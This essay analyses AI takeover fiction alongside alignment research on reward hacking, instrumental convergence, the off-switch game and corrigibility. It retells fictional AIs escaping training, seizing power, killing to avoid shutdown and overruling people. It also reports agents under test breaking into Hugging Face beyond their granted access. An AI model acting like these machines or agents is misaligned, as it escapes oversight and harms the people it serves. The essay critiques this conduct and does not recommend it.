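Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, also becomes self-aware before it attacks. The physicist David Deutsch calls the importance people give to this awakening a misconception in *Creative blocks*, an *Aeon Magazine* essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can think about anything a person can. In the Oxford Martin School's version of the essay, he says the misconception is "sufficient in itself to block any viable approach to AGI". He argues that self-awareness in the behavioural sense is easy to produce. Programmers could already write software that passes the mirror test, in which an animal or machine uses a mirror to work out facts about itself, but this would bring them no closer to AGI. He thinks an AGI would be self-aware, but only because it could be aware of every deep and subtle thing, including itself.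 On this view, self-awareness follows from general intelligence and can't be its cause.

The objection applies directly to *Wake*, because Webmind passes the mirror test twice. It first sees itself when Caitlin's implant shows her the structure of the web. Later she looks into a real mirror, and Webmind works out whose face it is seeing and sends the picture back to her. Both scenes are lovely, but on Deutsch's view neither explains much. Webmind is formidable because it can learn from anything it reads.

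Deutsch is arguing about intelligence, but his point matters even more for aims. Becoming self-aware doesn't give a being a reason to go on existing, still less a reason to rule. People find it natural that a self-aware machine would want to survive because evolution gave their ancestors a fear of death long before anyone was self-aware. A writer whose machine starts wanting things when it wakes up is relying on readers to assume that it has the same fear.

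### A goal from birth

The AI that narrates *Crystal Society* (2016) has a goal from the start, without any awakening. The book's description gives the goal as "to understand and gain the adoration of all humans". She and her brothers and sisters, each a separate mind, together control a robot called Socrates. The robot runs on a crystal computer that, according to the same description, seems too advanced for people to have made. In *Review of 'Crystal Society' on 'Goodreads'*, shurain describes the novel as heavily influenced by LessWrong, an online forum where many of the arguments about dangerous AI took shape. The novel reads like an illustration of one of those arguments, in which the goal comes first and the intelligence serves it.

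Her curiosity therefore has an explanation that Webmind's lacks. In passages quoted on Goodreads' *Crystal Society Quotes*, she works out that humour is a social reflex that evolved among apes in small groups to signal to one another, and she considers why explaining a joke kills it. Her interest in humour is practical, since someone who can't be funny is harder to adore.

The plot is about why wanting to be loved can be harmful. In *Crystal Mentality* (2017), the second book, the narrator, now called Face, is fleeing the people whose love she craves. She has hijacked an alien ship and is heading for Mars, where she has to win over settlers who went there to get away from advanced technology. Meanwhile, her siblings fight her for control of the body they share. She still wants what she wanted at the start, and stealing the ship helps her stay alive so that she can be admired.

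Her goal of being adored would also be flawed even if she never broke a law, because a clever enough machine could find it easier to win adoration through flattery or deceit than by deserving it. If her makers wanted a machine that was good for people, her goal is misaligned with theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small real counterpart, a system that got better only at convincing its evaluators.

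The siblings make it harder to say what the machine wants than it would be with a lone awakened mind. What the robot Socrates does depends on which sibling is winning their contest, so it could act on an aim that no single sibling holds. Face narrates as one of the siblings, and the reader learns the others' motives through her.

### What training puts into a system

Developers train present-day AI systems rather than writing down what they should want. A language model is a vast set of numbers that at first produces gibberish. Developers have the model predict what comes next in a text, and after each attempt an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make a better prediction more likely. After a great many adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including an argument, a computer program or a villain's speech.

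In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the system attempts tasks, and people or other programs score the results. Training then strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores and weakens the behaviour that earned low ones. The developers choose the tasks and the scoring but not the resulting tendency, because several tendencies can earn the same score.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a program trained on a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had become good at the game but had learned the wrong aim, and its training scores could not have revealed the mistake.

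Branwen builds *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) on this kind of process. The story is told in the third person, not by the AI, but long stretches follow the AI's perceptions and calculations. A researcher at a technology company called MoogleBook starts one more training run to satisfy a hostile reviewer, then goes out to the bars. The run is small enough to escape the reporting rules. It trains a system called HQU on a huge range of games, texts and web tasks, each with its own reward. At three in the morning, with nobody watching, HQU abruptly finds a better way of solving a whole class of problems, and the graphs show only a small bump.

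HQU has found the concept of an agent inside a world. "HQU now has an I," Branwen writes. With this concept, HQU can work out that something is training it and that its reward is a piece of software running on computers much like its own. It has already learned to manipulate other software. A system without a model of itself could not have connected those two facts, so self-awareness plays a larger part in this story than in Sawyer's, provided that it means only an accurate idea of one's own situation.

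HQU then reads an old text about Clippy, an imaginary AI that turns on its makers and pursues an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips. Its own history looks just like the training of such a machine, so it assigns a probability of 0.001 per cent to being Clippy. It imagines the story ending with Clippy in charge of the computers that set its reward and nobody able to interrupt them. It predicts a larger reward for that ending than any it has received.

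HQU then calculates the value of acting like Clippy by multiplying the probability that it is Clippy by the reward. If the reward were a billion times the usual one, a chance of one in 100,000 would still be worth 10,000 ordinary rewards. HQU starts to favour what Clippy would do, notices this, and counts it as evidence that it is Clippy. Branwen has the estimate climb to 0.1 per cent and keep rising by "1 log odds" an hour. If the logarithm is natural, the estimate would reach even odds in about seven hours. The loop is funny, but it is also a specific guess about how a story in the training data might affect a system trained on it.

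HQU understands that its makers didn't intend this, but it doesn't care. People would call it *reward hacking*, earning the score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. HQU escapes from its test environment and becomes Clippy. If nobody has noticed, lying low for years would give it better odds, but if people are already hunting for it, one blow would finish it, and it decides to act fast. Within weeks its copies have spread over the world's computers, nanomachines have reduced people to "gray goo", and the remaining nuclear missiles launch because Clippy isn't quite certain that the universe is empty.

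Near the end, the narrator assures the reader that the machine isn't really conscious. It only fake-plans and fake-learns, and takes fake actions in a fake-learned world. The narrator then adds, "(The deaths, however, are real.)" Branwen is mocking critics who think an AI without an inner life can't be dangerous. He is right that it can be, since nothing in his plot depends on whether Clippy is conscious.

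The step from receiving reward to wanting it is more doubtful. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward shapes a system's habits without necessarily becoming something the system values. The program in the coin game had learned to run right but showed no sign of caring about its score. Branwen's version is partly defensible because HQU chooses between plans by predicting their reward, and such a system might well prefer a plan to seize the reward itself. But he had to give it that design and a good deal of luck, which he admits in the story.

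### Why most goals make power useful

Webmind, Face and Clippy want different things, but all three need to keep running, and two of them steal to do it. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a general argument for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Suppose a robot wants only to play good chess. It has a reason to resist being turned off, because then it couldn't play. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would improve its game, and to protect its goal, because if someone changed it, the robot would stop trying to play well. Omohundro expected tendencies like these in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers took care to counteract them.

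The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and later in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguishes final goals, which an agent values for themselves, from instrumental goals, which it values because they help it achieve its final goals. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine needn't have wise or kind aims. Sawyer's reviewer at Logos Con Carne thinks instead that intelligence and morality tend to rise together. Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that the same few instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, are useful for very different final goals.

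A machine might have ten possible futures, one that follows from shutdown and nine that remain open if it stays on. If it values the ten at random, its favourite will be among the nine in nine cases out of ten, and it will then avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved a far more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), showing that in many environments, most possible reward functions make it best to keep options open.

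The proof concerns machines that choose perfectly and whose goals are drawn from the whole range of possible goals. Real systems meet neither condition, and the main criticism starts there. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to survive and dominate. Animals got that drive from evolution, but nobody has to build it into a machine. A trained system may have only a collection of habits and limited tasks, with no overall goal that more power would serve.

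The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. If you ask it to fetch the coffee, it has a reason to stop you from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine a goal like that without safeguards. Both sides accept that a single-minded planner would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether people will build one and whether the safeguards would hold.

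Russell's reply shows that a survival instinct is unnecessary, but it shows less about takeover, since a robot that wants to stay on until the coffee arrives has no reason to seize power. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also found the general claim weaker than Bostrom supposed. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he analyzed the choices of agents with random desires and found some tendency to preserve those desires and to keep options open, but no general tendency to acquire resources. Commercial demand strengthens the worry. Customers want systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the longer the task, the more often an interruption or a shortage will get in the way. Branwen makes the same point in passing when he notes that agents are more useful than tools to MoogleBook.

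The argument suits novelists because they can give the machine a modest or even touching aim and still arrive at a struggle for power. A narrator's contempt for people needs a separate explanation, because a machine could seize the power stations without having any opinion of humanity.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, and OpenAI had not given them Hugging Face as a target. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the company's discovery of the attack to 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

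METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning and published its findings in August 2026. Of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation, some 700 joined in. METR judged that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers, as one might guess.

That motive is closer to Branwen's story than to Sawyer's, because it does not require the agents to have become conscious. Training had shaped them through scores, and they pursued a score so strongly that they went where they were not supposed to go and gained access their developers had not granted, much as Omohundro would have predicted.

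The resemblance has limits. Understanding the scoring would help an agent that cared only about its reward, but it would equally help one that was trying to do the task properly and wasn't sure what counted as success. METR had to infer the motive from records, much as Asimov's Susan Calvin does with the Machines, and an AI system's stated reasoning does not always reflect what caused its behaviour. OpenAI had also asked these agents to break into computers, so the break-in may have come less from a general desire for resources than from the agents continuing their assigned job in the wrong place.

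## The argument that humanity cannot be trusted

The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how a test was scored, which required no view of humanity. Fictional machines that take over usually have such a view, and those that narrate have a whole book to argue for it. Much of their evidence is good. People do pollute, start wars, drive badly and fear what they can't control, and a reader will struggle to answer the machine by defending humanity's record.

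People make terrible mistakes, but it doesn't follow that a machine should decide for them, since the machine may make worse ones. Even a machine that made fewer would have to explain why better judgement gives it a right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls skipping this step the expert/boss fallacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, knows more about medicine than her patients do but still needs their consent to operate.

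### An answer to the climate

In *After World* (Urbanski, 2023), humanity asks an AI how to stop a runaway, accelerating environmental collapse. Its answer is to remove humans from the ecosystem, because their activity is causing the collapse and their attempts to stop it have failed.

In *After World*, Helen McColpin explains in The Massachusetts Review, an AI named JENNI makes people sterile with a virus called S. Sen, an eighteen-year-old from New York State, is the last person alive. She works as an official witness, recording nature's recovery in return for a little food while her own body fails. The narrator is another AI, storyworker ad39-393a-7fbc, which has to turn her life into a story for an archive of humanity and upload her to a virtual world called Maia. It digests 64,213 books to prepare, and then falls in love with her. JENNI, not the narrator, condemned humanity. The narrator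 inherits JENNI's case as history, and becomes steadily less able to treat Sen as just a part of that history.

JENNI interprets its instruction narrowly. People who ask how to save the environment expect to go on living in it, but it doesn't occur to them to say so. Leaving out that condition is a simple case of goal misspecification.

JENNI's answer was also only advice, and giving it did not give JENNI the authority to act on it. In her review *After World*, Kristen Coates (2024) describes people as "ostensibly" rejecting the proposal, sure that nobody would cause human extinction to save the planet. The virus spreads anyway, and the authorities turn to easing humanity out. The word "ostensibly" leaves open the possibility that somebody in power accepted the proposal, though that person would have had no more right than JENNI to decide for everyone else.

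Sen's two mothers are a good test of the argument because they accept its premises. They belong to a family of scientists and nature lovers who have studied climate change and done what they could about it. When they learn about S, they feel only fear and pain. McColpin takes this as a sign that people are too self-absorbed to give up their lives for the Earth. But a sacrifice has to be chosen, and nobody asked the mothers to make one. The official consolation, that their deaths will let the Earth heal, treats those deaths as a gift they should be proud of.

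Brendan Nugent's *The Sentient Ones* (2025) starts from the same emergency but leaves people alive. In the Britain of 2070, calm humanoid robots have stopped global warming. They then herd people into something called "Conversion Enlightenment", according to The Portobello Bookshop's *The Sentient Ones*. Cliftop Publishing's *AI and the price of salvation* (2026), a promotional piece from the firm that helped edit and launch the novel, reports that the AI has concluded that stability matters more than liberty, compliance more than consent, order more than compassion, and collective outcomes more than individual suffering. The results include lifelong solitary confinement and punitive amputations.

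These conclusions rank some values above others, so they can't follow from climate data alone, though Cliftop describes them as logical. A machine could know exactly how fast the planet was warming and how to stop it, and still have no reason to put compliance above consent unless it already valued compliance more. Nugent seems to see this, since he says that the AI is sincerely committed to saving the planet but doesn't share human moral values. Chronos Publishing, a small independent press, published his book. Clive Simpson, who runs Cliftop, published his own thriller about AI and climate breakdown, *Flood Waters Down* (2026), under the Cliftop name, so that book is close to self-published.

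### To guard men from harm

The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) want to look after people. The story is in the third person and follows Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. One afternoon he finds a new shop full of small, black, graceful robots called humanoids. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and they explain it to him so patiently and so often that the reader gets nearly as full a case as a machine narrator could make.

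The argument is that people come to harm by doing things for themselves, and that the humanoids can do all of those things better. The humanoids have sharper senses, and a single brain that never sleeps or forgets controls them all from the planet Wing IV. By this reasoning, anything that people still do is a needless risk. When Underhill drives through a red light, the humanoid that stops him says that driving is too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. He tells another that he would rather run his own business and support his own family, but it replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive.

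The directive requires the humanoids to serve, obey and guard, but it doesn't specify what to do when a person orders them to stop guarding. The humanoids put guarding first, although the directive lists it last, so they obey only orders that a perfectly cautious guardian would allow. The wording doesn't require this interpretation, which is the one that gives them the most power.

The humanoids are careful to follow formal procedures, though. They offer free trials, ask Underhill to sign a form assigning them his property, and suggest that he consult his attorney. "You have no choice, really," one of them adds. By the end of the day the bank, impressed by the size of the humanoids' deposit, has refused him another loan and threatened him with bankruptcy. He can still decide when to sign, but he no longer has any real chance to refuse.

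Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. An earlier discovery of his had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he designed the robots so that no human could misuse them, which also meant that no human could correct them. He tries to destroy the brain on Wing IV with a beam and fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he comes back with no memory of his former life, saying that he is happy. Underhill goes home and sits with folded hands, because there is nothing left to do. Colossus only predicts that Forbin will learn to love it, but the humanoids can produce such feelings by surgery, so a patient's gratitude afterward is not evidence that the operation was right.

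Williamson later traced the feeling of the story to his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico. His mother, terrified of the dangers around them, kept him in a crib too long, and he could not hate the people who confined him because he loved them. The humanoids consider the risk that a child who climbs out of a crib might fall, but not that climbing out is also how he learns to manage without one.

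Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids robots to harm people or, through inaction, to let them come to harm. In his story "Little Lost Robot", people have to work near radiation too weak to hurt them, and the robots keep wrecking themselves by rushing in to save them. The engineers respond by building some robots without the clause about inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to. The clause gives a machine a reason to interfere in almost everything people do, but a machine built without it may let them die. Lawmakers face a similar difficulty, and the law punishes people much more often for harming strangers than for failing to rescue them.

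In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines extend the First Law from protecting individuals to protecting humanity. *Robots and Empire* (1985) later named this version the Zeroth Law. It outranks the other laws, so a robot may hurt some people for the sake of humanity.

The robot Giskard, who can read and alter minds, is the first to act on it. He lets a man set off a process that will slowly make the Earth's crust radioactive, because he believes that people will be better off if they have to leave and settle the galaxy. Nobody on Earth has a say. The strain of breaking the First Law for an uncertain benefit destroys Giskard's brain. The later history of Asimov's galaxy proves him right, but real decision-makers can't count on being proved right.

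In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Giskard's friend Daneel admits that the robots could never apply the Zeroth Law in practice. A robot can observe an injury to a person, he says, but "Humanity is an abstraction." That abstraction also makes the law so useful to a ruler. A woman can tell a robot that she is injured, or that she would rather take the risk, but humanity as a whole can't, so the robot speaks on its behalf.

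Deni Ellis Béchard gives much the same order to a more modern machine in his 2025 novel *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine*. Its single task, according to the publisher, Milkweed, is "to never harm humans and to protect them". Tong Zhou, reviewing the novel for Harvard Review, compares the machine to a giant language model and calls it a probabilistic system, not a sentient one. The United States has split in two after a second civil war, so evidence that people harm one another is easy to find. According to Foreword Reviews, the machine becomes convinced that only seclusion is safe. Billions of people wake up alone in rooms of blue light, each with a simulated world to live in.

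The logic is hard to fault if harm means only what one person does to another, because nobody can hit or shoot a person who is never in the same room. Milkweed's page describes the machine as overriding its programming, while Publishers Weekly's *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine* describes it as isolating people to fulfil its mandate. Both can be true if the machine follows its instructions literally and ignores the people who wrote them. The descriptions also differ on the mandate itself, which is protection according to Milkweed and happiness according to Zhou and Publishers Weekly. These would call for different worlds, since a machine could protect people well and still leave them miserable, or keep them happy while deceiving them. The machine raises Jonah, a boy who is one of the main characters, by itself. If he grows up to approve of the arrangement, he will be judging it by standards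 the machine taught him.

### Brittle and the off switch

In C. Robert Cargill's *Sea of Rust* (2017), a machine kills to protect itself. The first-person narrator is Brittle, a robot built as a Caregiver, according to *Paul Di Filippo reviews C. Robert Cargill* (2017). She tells her story thirty years after the robots won their war and killed every human. She says people could forget about death for most of their lives, but robots could not: "We knew shutdown was always a moment away." If robots think and feel, and their owners can end them at any time, no robot is safe while there are owners.

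Cargill gives this fear a good deal of support. In the prequel, *Day Zero*, according to Publishers Weekly, the state tries to claim a robot named Isaac after his owner dies without an heir. Isaac argues that "no thinking thing should be another thing's property". The US president frees him, and he founds a community of freed robots in the old industrial Midwest. During his speech marking the town's incorporation, terrorists set off a bomb that destroys him and his followers.

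But the same events also count against the robots' conclusion. Isaac was freed by a human president and killed by terrorists. Some people wanted the robots dead and had the means to kill them, but the robots fought the war as if this were true of everyone. Mal Warwick on Books describes how the robots, directed by an AI, poured mercury into the world's drinking water and killed the animals along with the people. A right of self-defence covers force against an attacker, but not the killing of children or animals.

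The fear of a robot uprising also makes one more likely. People who expect an uprising want an off switch within reach, and robots who see the switch have a reason to rise before anyone uses it. Thomas Hobbes described the same problem in *Leviathan* (1651), where people without a government distrust one another so much that even those who would have been content to live quietly attack first. His remedy was an authority strong enough to make promises reliable. Isaac's freedom was a small start toward this, a promise by the state that robots could hold people to, but the robots gave up on it after one atrocity.

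Winning the war does not make Brittle safe either. The Los Angeles Times notes that two giant AIs are now fighting over the few independent robots left, and they absorb the ones they catch. Brittle wanders the wasteland looking for spare parts, and she could lose her mind to one of these AIs as completely as she could once have lost it to an owner. She is also an unreliable judge of whether the war was necessary. After a career of looking after the old and the young, she spent three years at the front killing men, women and children. If people were not going to switch her off, she murdered them for nothing, so she has a strong reason to believe that they were.

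### A machine that declines to rule

The machine in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* has a lower opinion of people than any of these, but it doesn't want to govern them. Lem published the first part in Polish in 1973 and the complete book in 1981, and it appeared in English as part of *Imaginary Magnitude* (1984). Most of the book is lectures by the machine, a supercomputer, with a foreword and an afterword by fictional scholars.

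The American military builds Golem XIV as a strategist. It declares that it has no interest in military doctrine or in the position of the United States in the world, and a threat to dismantle it does not change its mind. It ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists about humanity. It tells them that living bodies are only the means by which genes copy themselves. It argues that evolution has got worse as engineering, because algae can live directly on sunlight while the grander animals that came later have to eat other creatures. In its view, intelligence was a makeshift solution that helped one kind of ape to survive, and people have mistaken themselves for the purpose of evolution. It says they can either stay as they are or give up the human form and become something more intelligent.

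In a later lecture Golem talks about itself and possible minds that would surpass it as far as it surpasses people. It eventually stops speaking, and the scholars can only guess why.

Golem has contempt for people but doesn't claim power over them, because nothing in the human world matters enough to it. A biologist can think very little of an ant's intelligence without feeling that she ought to run the nest. Lem's ladder of minds also weakens any machine's claim that it has a right to rule because it is cleverer. If people had to submit to Golem for that reason, Golem would have to submit to the next mind up, and no machine in these novels offers to do that. Indifference doesn't guarantee safety, because a machine that thought as little of people as Golem does, but wanted more computers, would have the motive that Omohundro described.

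### The off-switch game

The machines that do want to rule talk a lot about how often people are wrong but say very little about how often they are wrong themselves. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model that requires both error rates. Stuart Russell, who gave the example of a coffee-fetching robot with a reason to avoid interruption, also worked on the paper.

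In the game, a robot wants what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering one action, whose value to her, U, may be positive or negative. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

If she always judges correctly, the robot can never lose by waiting, even when it is nearly certain that its plan is good. She will allow a good action and stop a bad one, which is what the robot wants. The robot learns from her decision whether U is above or below zero, and free information never makes a sensible decision worse on average. The robot therefore has a positive reason to leave the switch alone as long as it has any doubt.

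A human who makes mistakes changes this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and E stands for the average over everything that the robot thinks U might be. The first part is what the robot expects from waiting. The second is the better of its two alternatives, acting at once or switching itself off. It should defer when Δ is above zero. In their main version of the model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake. The incentive shrinks as her choices become more random, and it also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain.

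They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and argue that the car should not offer such a young passenger a way to shut it down. So the model does not require a machine to always defer, and the humanoids could cite it in their own support.

A simplified case, not in the paper, makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose the action gains S with probability p, which is above one half, and otherwise loses S. Switching off has a value of zero. The human misjudges the action with probability e, whether it is good or bad.

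If the robot acts alone, its expected gain is pS − (1 − p)S = (2p − 1)S. If it defers, it gains S when the action is good and the human allows it, and loses S when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake. Its expected gain is then p(1 − e)S − (1 − p)eS = (p − e)S. Deferring is better only if p − e > 2p − 1, which simplifies to e < 1 − p.

The robot's own chance of being wrong is 1 − p, so it should defer if the human's is lower. The figures below are for S = 100 and a human who misjudges one action in five.

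| Robot's confidence (p) | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to this human | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 40 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 50 | 55 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 80 | 70 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 98 | 79 | 1% |

The human is equally fallible in every row. A robot that is 60 per cent sure of its plan should listen to her and one that is 90 per cent sure should not, so the robot's confidence alone decides the outcome. A narrator that argues only from human folly has therefore supported its estimate of human error but not its confidence in its own plan, and it needs both. The humanoids are so sure of themselves that they would overrule humans at any error rate above zero, and one red light is enough for them to take away Underhill's car.

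### What the calculation leaves out

The p in this calculation is the robot's confidence in its plans, which may not match how often they are good. Suppose a robot is 90 per cent sure of its plans but only 60 per cent of them are good. Faced with the same human, it acts alone expecting 80 and gets 20, when deferring would have brought 40. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise concludes from their result that the robot's uncertainty has to be finely balanced, because a robot with too much of it would keep asking permission and be little use.

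The robot also has to estimate e, and it can get that wrong too. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the researcher Ryan Carey objected that a robot with mistaken starting beliefs about people's values or rationality can still resist correction within the framework meant to prevent it. A machine that had learned about people mainly from histories of their wars might well start with such beliefs. In a takeover novel, the machine narrating the story makes both estimates and reports the result itself.

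In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the robot can learn what the human wants only by watching what she does with the switch. They acknowledge that a robot with other ways to find out might disable the switch first, study her, and then decide. This limitation is awkward for takeover fiction, where machine narrators usually have plenty of other ways to learn what people want. Many of them read people's messages and watch through their cameras, which reduces their need to ask.

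The game also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that getting an AI to do even that is a hard open problem. Brittle isn't trying to serve her owners. She would lose everything if she were shut down, so she can't value shutdown at zero, and she learns nothing about what would be good for her from an owner's attempt to switch her off. Greater uncertainty about what humans want would not make her more willing to accept shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to modify any goal, including a selfish one, so that an AI has no reason to prevent a shutdown or to provoke one.

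Another possibility, which *The Veto Variable* attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano, is to reward deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, in the hope that deference becomes a stable habit. An AI with that habit might accept the whole case against humanity and still let people switch it off, because its deference would not depend on a good opinion of them. It is an open question whether training can produce such a dependable habit.

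The simplified case assumes that failure does as much harm as success does good, which is not true of takeovers. Suppose the harm from failure is five times the gain from success. At p = 0.9, acting alone is then worth 0.4S and deferring is worth (0.9 − 1.4e)S, so the robot should defer to a human who errs up to about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent in the simplified case. If the harm is more than nine times the gain, acting alone is worse than doing nothing, however often humans err. Human extinction must be well past that point on any reckoning that gives weight to human lives. JENNI avoids this conclusion only because its instructions mention the climate and nothing else.

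The machine also has only one attempt. If it makes a mistake it can undo, it can notice what went wrong and ask people what they think. It can't do that after releasing a sterilising virus, so it needs to be right the first time about something nobody has ever tried.

Finally, people's choices matter in the game only for their results. If the robot overrules the human and her life goes better, that counts as a pure gain. Most people would still feel that they had lost something, and it is easy to add a term for that loss. If being overruled is itself a loss of size A, the robot should defer whenever e is less than 1 − p + A/S. With A at three-tenths of S, even a robot that is 90 per cent sure should defer to someone who is wrong up to 40 per cent of the time.

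That repair still lets the robot decide how much her freedom is worth, and a robot that wanted to rule could set the value very low. Many people would say that others must respect a person's right to run their own life without weighing it against other benefits. The toddler in the car doesn't have that right yet, but this doesn't give the car the right to run her life. Her parents chose the school and told the car to take her there. They can call it back, and in about fifteen years she will be able to choose where it goes.

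## How the machine gains control

A machine that thinks it should rule still has to go from answering questions to giving orders that nobody can overrule. Novelists have mostly used four routes: people hand over their work until they can't take it back, or the machine rises through human institutions, spreads secretly through computer networks, or attacks. Every route has a last moment when somebody could still stop the machine, though on the slowest route nobody notices that moment pass.

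### Handing over the work

Hannes Alfvén wrote *The Tale of the Big Computer* because his daughter Inger wanted a fairy tale for her five-year-old son, who was tired of Winnie the Pooh. According to Anna Lundh's essay on Alfvén in the magazine Triple Canopy, the first draft had two male engineers, a woman with red lips and very flat dialogue. Inger told him to try another angle, so he had a historian living in the future tell the story instead. This change removed the characters, leaving no one to argue with the historian.

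The historian begins with the formation of the Earth and treats everything since as preparation for the computer. In Alfvén's mock account of evolution, nature first tries to make computers directly out of rock. Geology supplies the right minerals but can't assemble them, so nature takes the longer route of developing living things first. Nerves are an early and rather slow kind of wiring. Mammals outlast the dinosaurs because their nervous systems react faster, which makes them more like computers. In the historian's view, humanity's true greatness is that it alone could see that the purpose of evolution was to produce computers.

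The historian concedes that a strict account would assume less purpose, but still treats the computer as the goal of evolution. On this view, the people who gave up power to the computer were only helping history along, and anyone who resisted was obstructing it.

The first computer starts work in a small laboratory, which some say was a converted stable. Dates are counted from that moment, with B.C. meaning "Before Computer" and A.D. "After Data", although researchers later find that the clock was wrong by six microseconds. Schlock Value thought this parody of Christianity led nowhere, but the reverence also limits what people say about the machines. In the historian's time, they say out of respect that engineers assisted at the first computer's arrival, never that they constructed it, and they avoid the word "factory" for the places where new ones originate. People who can't say they made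 the machines will find it harder to claim a right to change them.

The historian is much less sure about human motives. Scholars of its time can't explain why people built big cities, but they have three theories: that people were stupid, that they were copying termites, or that every civilisation has an urge to pile up stone. The historian adds that sitting in a traffic jam and holding a wheel may have been a form of religious contemplation. This is the funniest part of the book, but it also weakens the historian's authority, because the historian judges people unfit to govern themselves without understanding why they drove to work.

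Computers first take over the bookkeeping and then the running of the factories, leaving managers only the important decisions. In Alfvén's example, a manager must choose between three plans, and the computer predicts that one will make a loss, one a small profit and one a large profit. He can't check the calculation, so he just picks the biggest number, which the computer can do in less than a microsecond. He begins to leave the choice to the computer when he goes on holiday, and later the computers draw up the plans too. Once computers do the buying, they also replace human salesmen, because "only a computer could out-talk a computer."

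Each decision the managers make is sensible given the one before, and the workers who lose their jobs become programmers and maintenance staff.

Computers take over the courts too. A legal computer passes sentence about a second after receiving the evidence, and a convicted person can appeal by finding a mistake in the mile-long tapes that record its reasoning. Everyone must wear a minitotal, a wrist device that reports where they are and sounds an alarm if they try to remove it. Psychological computers pick out people likely to commit crimes and have them interned for treatment. The historian says that a dictator could have done terrible things with the minitotal, and that it was fortunate it was introduced under the most perfect democracy ever devised.

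Ministers lose power when they are tricked into approving a new computer for the administration. They can't tell from its wiring diagram that it will replace them, and when they find out, none of them knows how to program it. They keep the right to sign their names once on every mile of its tape. Every citizen then becomes a member of parliament under a system the historian calls the Complete Freedom Democracy. Computers rank the proposals, with the best always first. Few people can follow the details, so most citizens install an automatic voter, which votes yes on Proposal No. 1 and no on everything else.

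Anyone may switch the automatic voter off, just as anyone may appeal against a court sentence. People keep these rights but no longer have the knowledge to use them. A voter who doubts Proposal No. 1 would have to understand a bill that took the computers a long time to work out.

### The collapse and the blame

One day the screens go silent, and then the electricity, food deliveries and heating stop. Nobody understands the system well enough to restart it, because the knowledge is stored in computers that have no power. Within a year most people are dead, and the survivors are raiding museums for axes.

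The historian says nobody knows the cause and offers several theories. A central computer may have cut off its own electricity by mistake, or the computers may have sent the machines that ran the power supply to work on another fault. According to a third theory, the officials who reorganised society had abolished every job but their own and then fought each other for control of the network, in a war that may have lasted less than a second. Others blame Parkinson's Law, the joke that bureaucracies grow whether or not they have work to do.

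The first two theories blame the machines, and the last two blame people. A few pages later, the historian treats "the bureaucratic disaster" as settled fact and blames it on human greed for power. SF Encyclopedia's *Johannesson, Olof* states that human intervention causes the disaster, and Lundh's summary also blames human error. Alfvén's historian is an unreliable narrator, so calm that even careful readers have mistaken its verdict for what happens in the novel.

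The survivors rebuild civilisation without working computers, and eventually get the computers running again. Because they have decided that people caused the collapse, they hand control to the computers a second time and remove people from anything important. Computers take over their own maintenance. About a hundred of the most advanced are linked to make a supercomputer. It can build more like itself from raw materials mined by machines, so the computers no longer need people.

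This point of no return could have come earlier. Before the disaster, somebody proposed letting computers maintain themselves, but officials blocked the plan because maintenance was how they kept control. The historian calls these officials a greedy clique, and they may well have been greedy, but they were also the last people who could have switched the system off.

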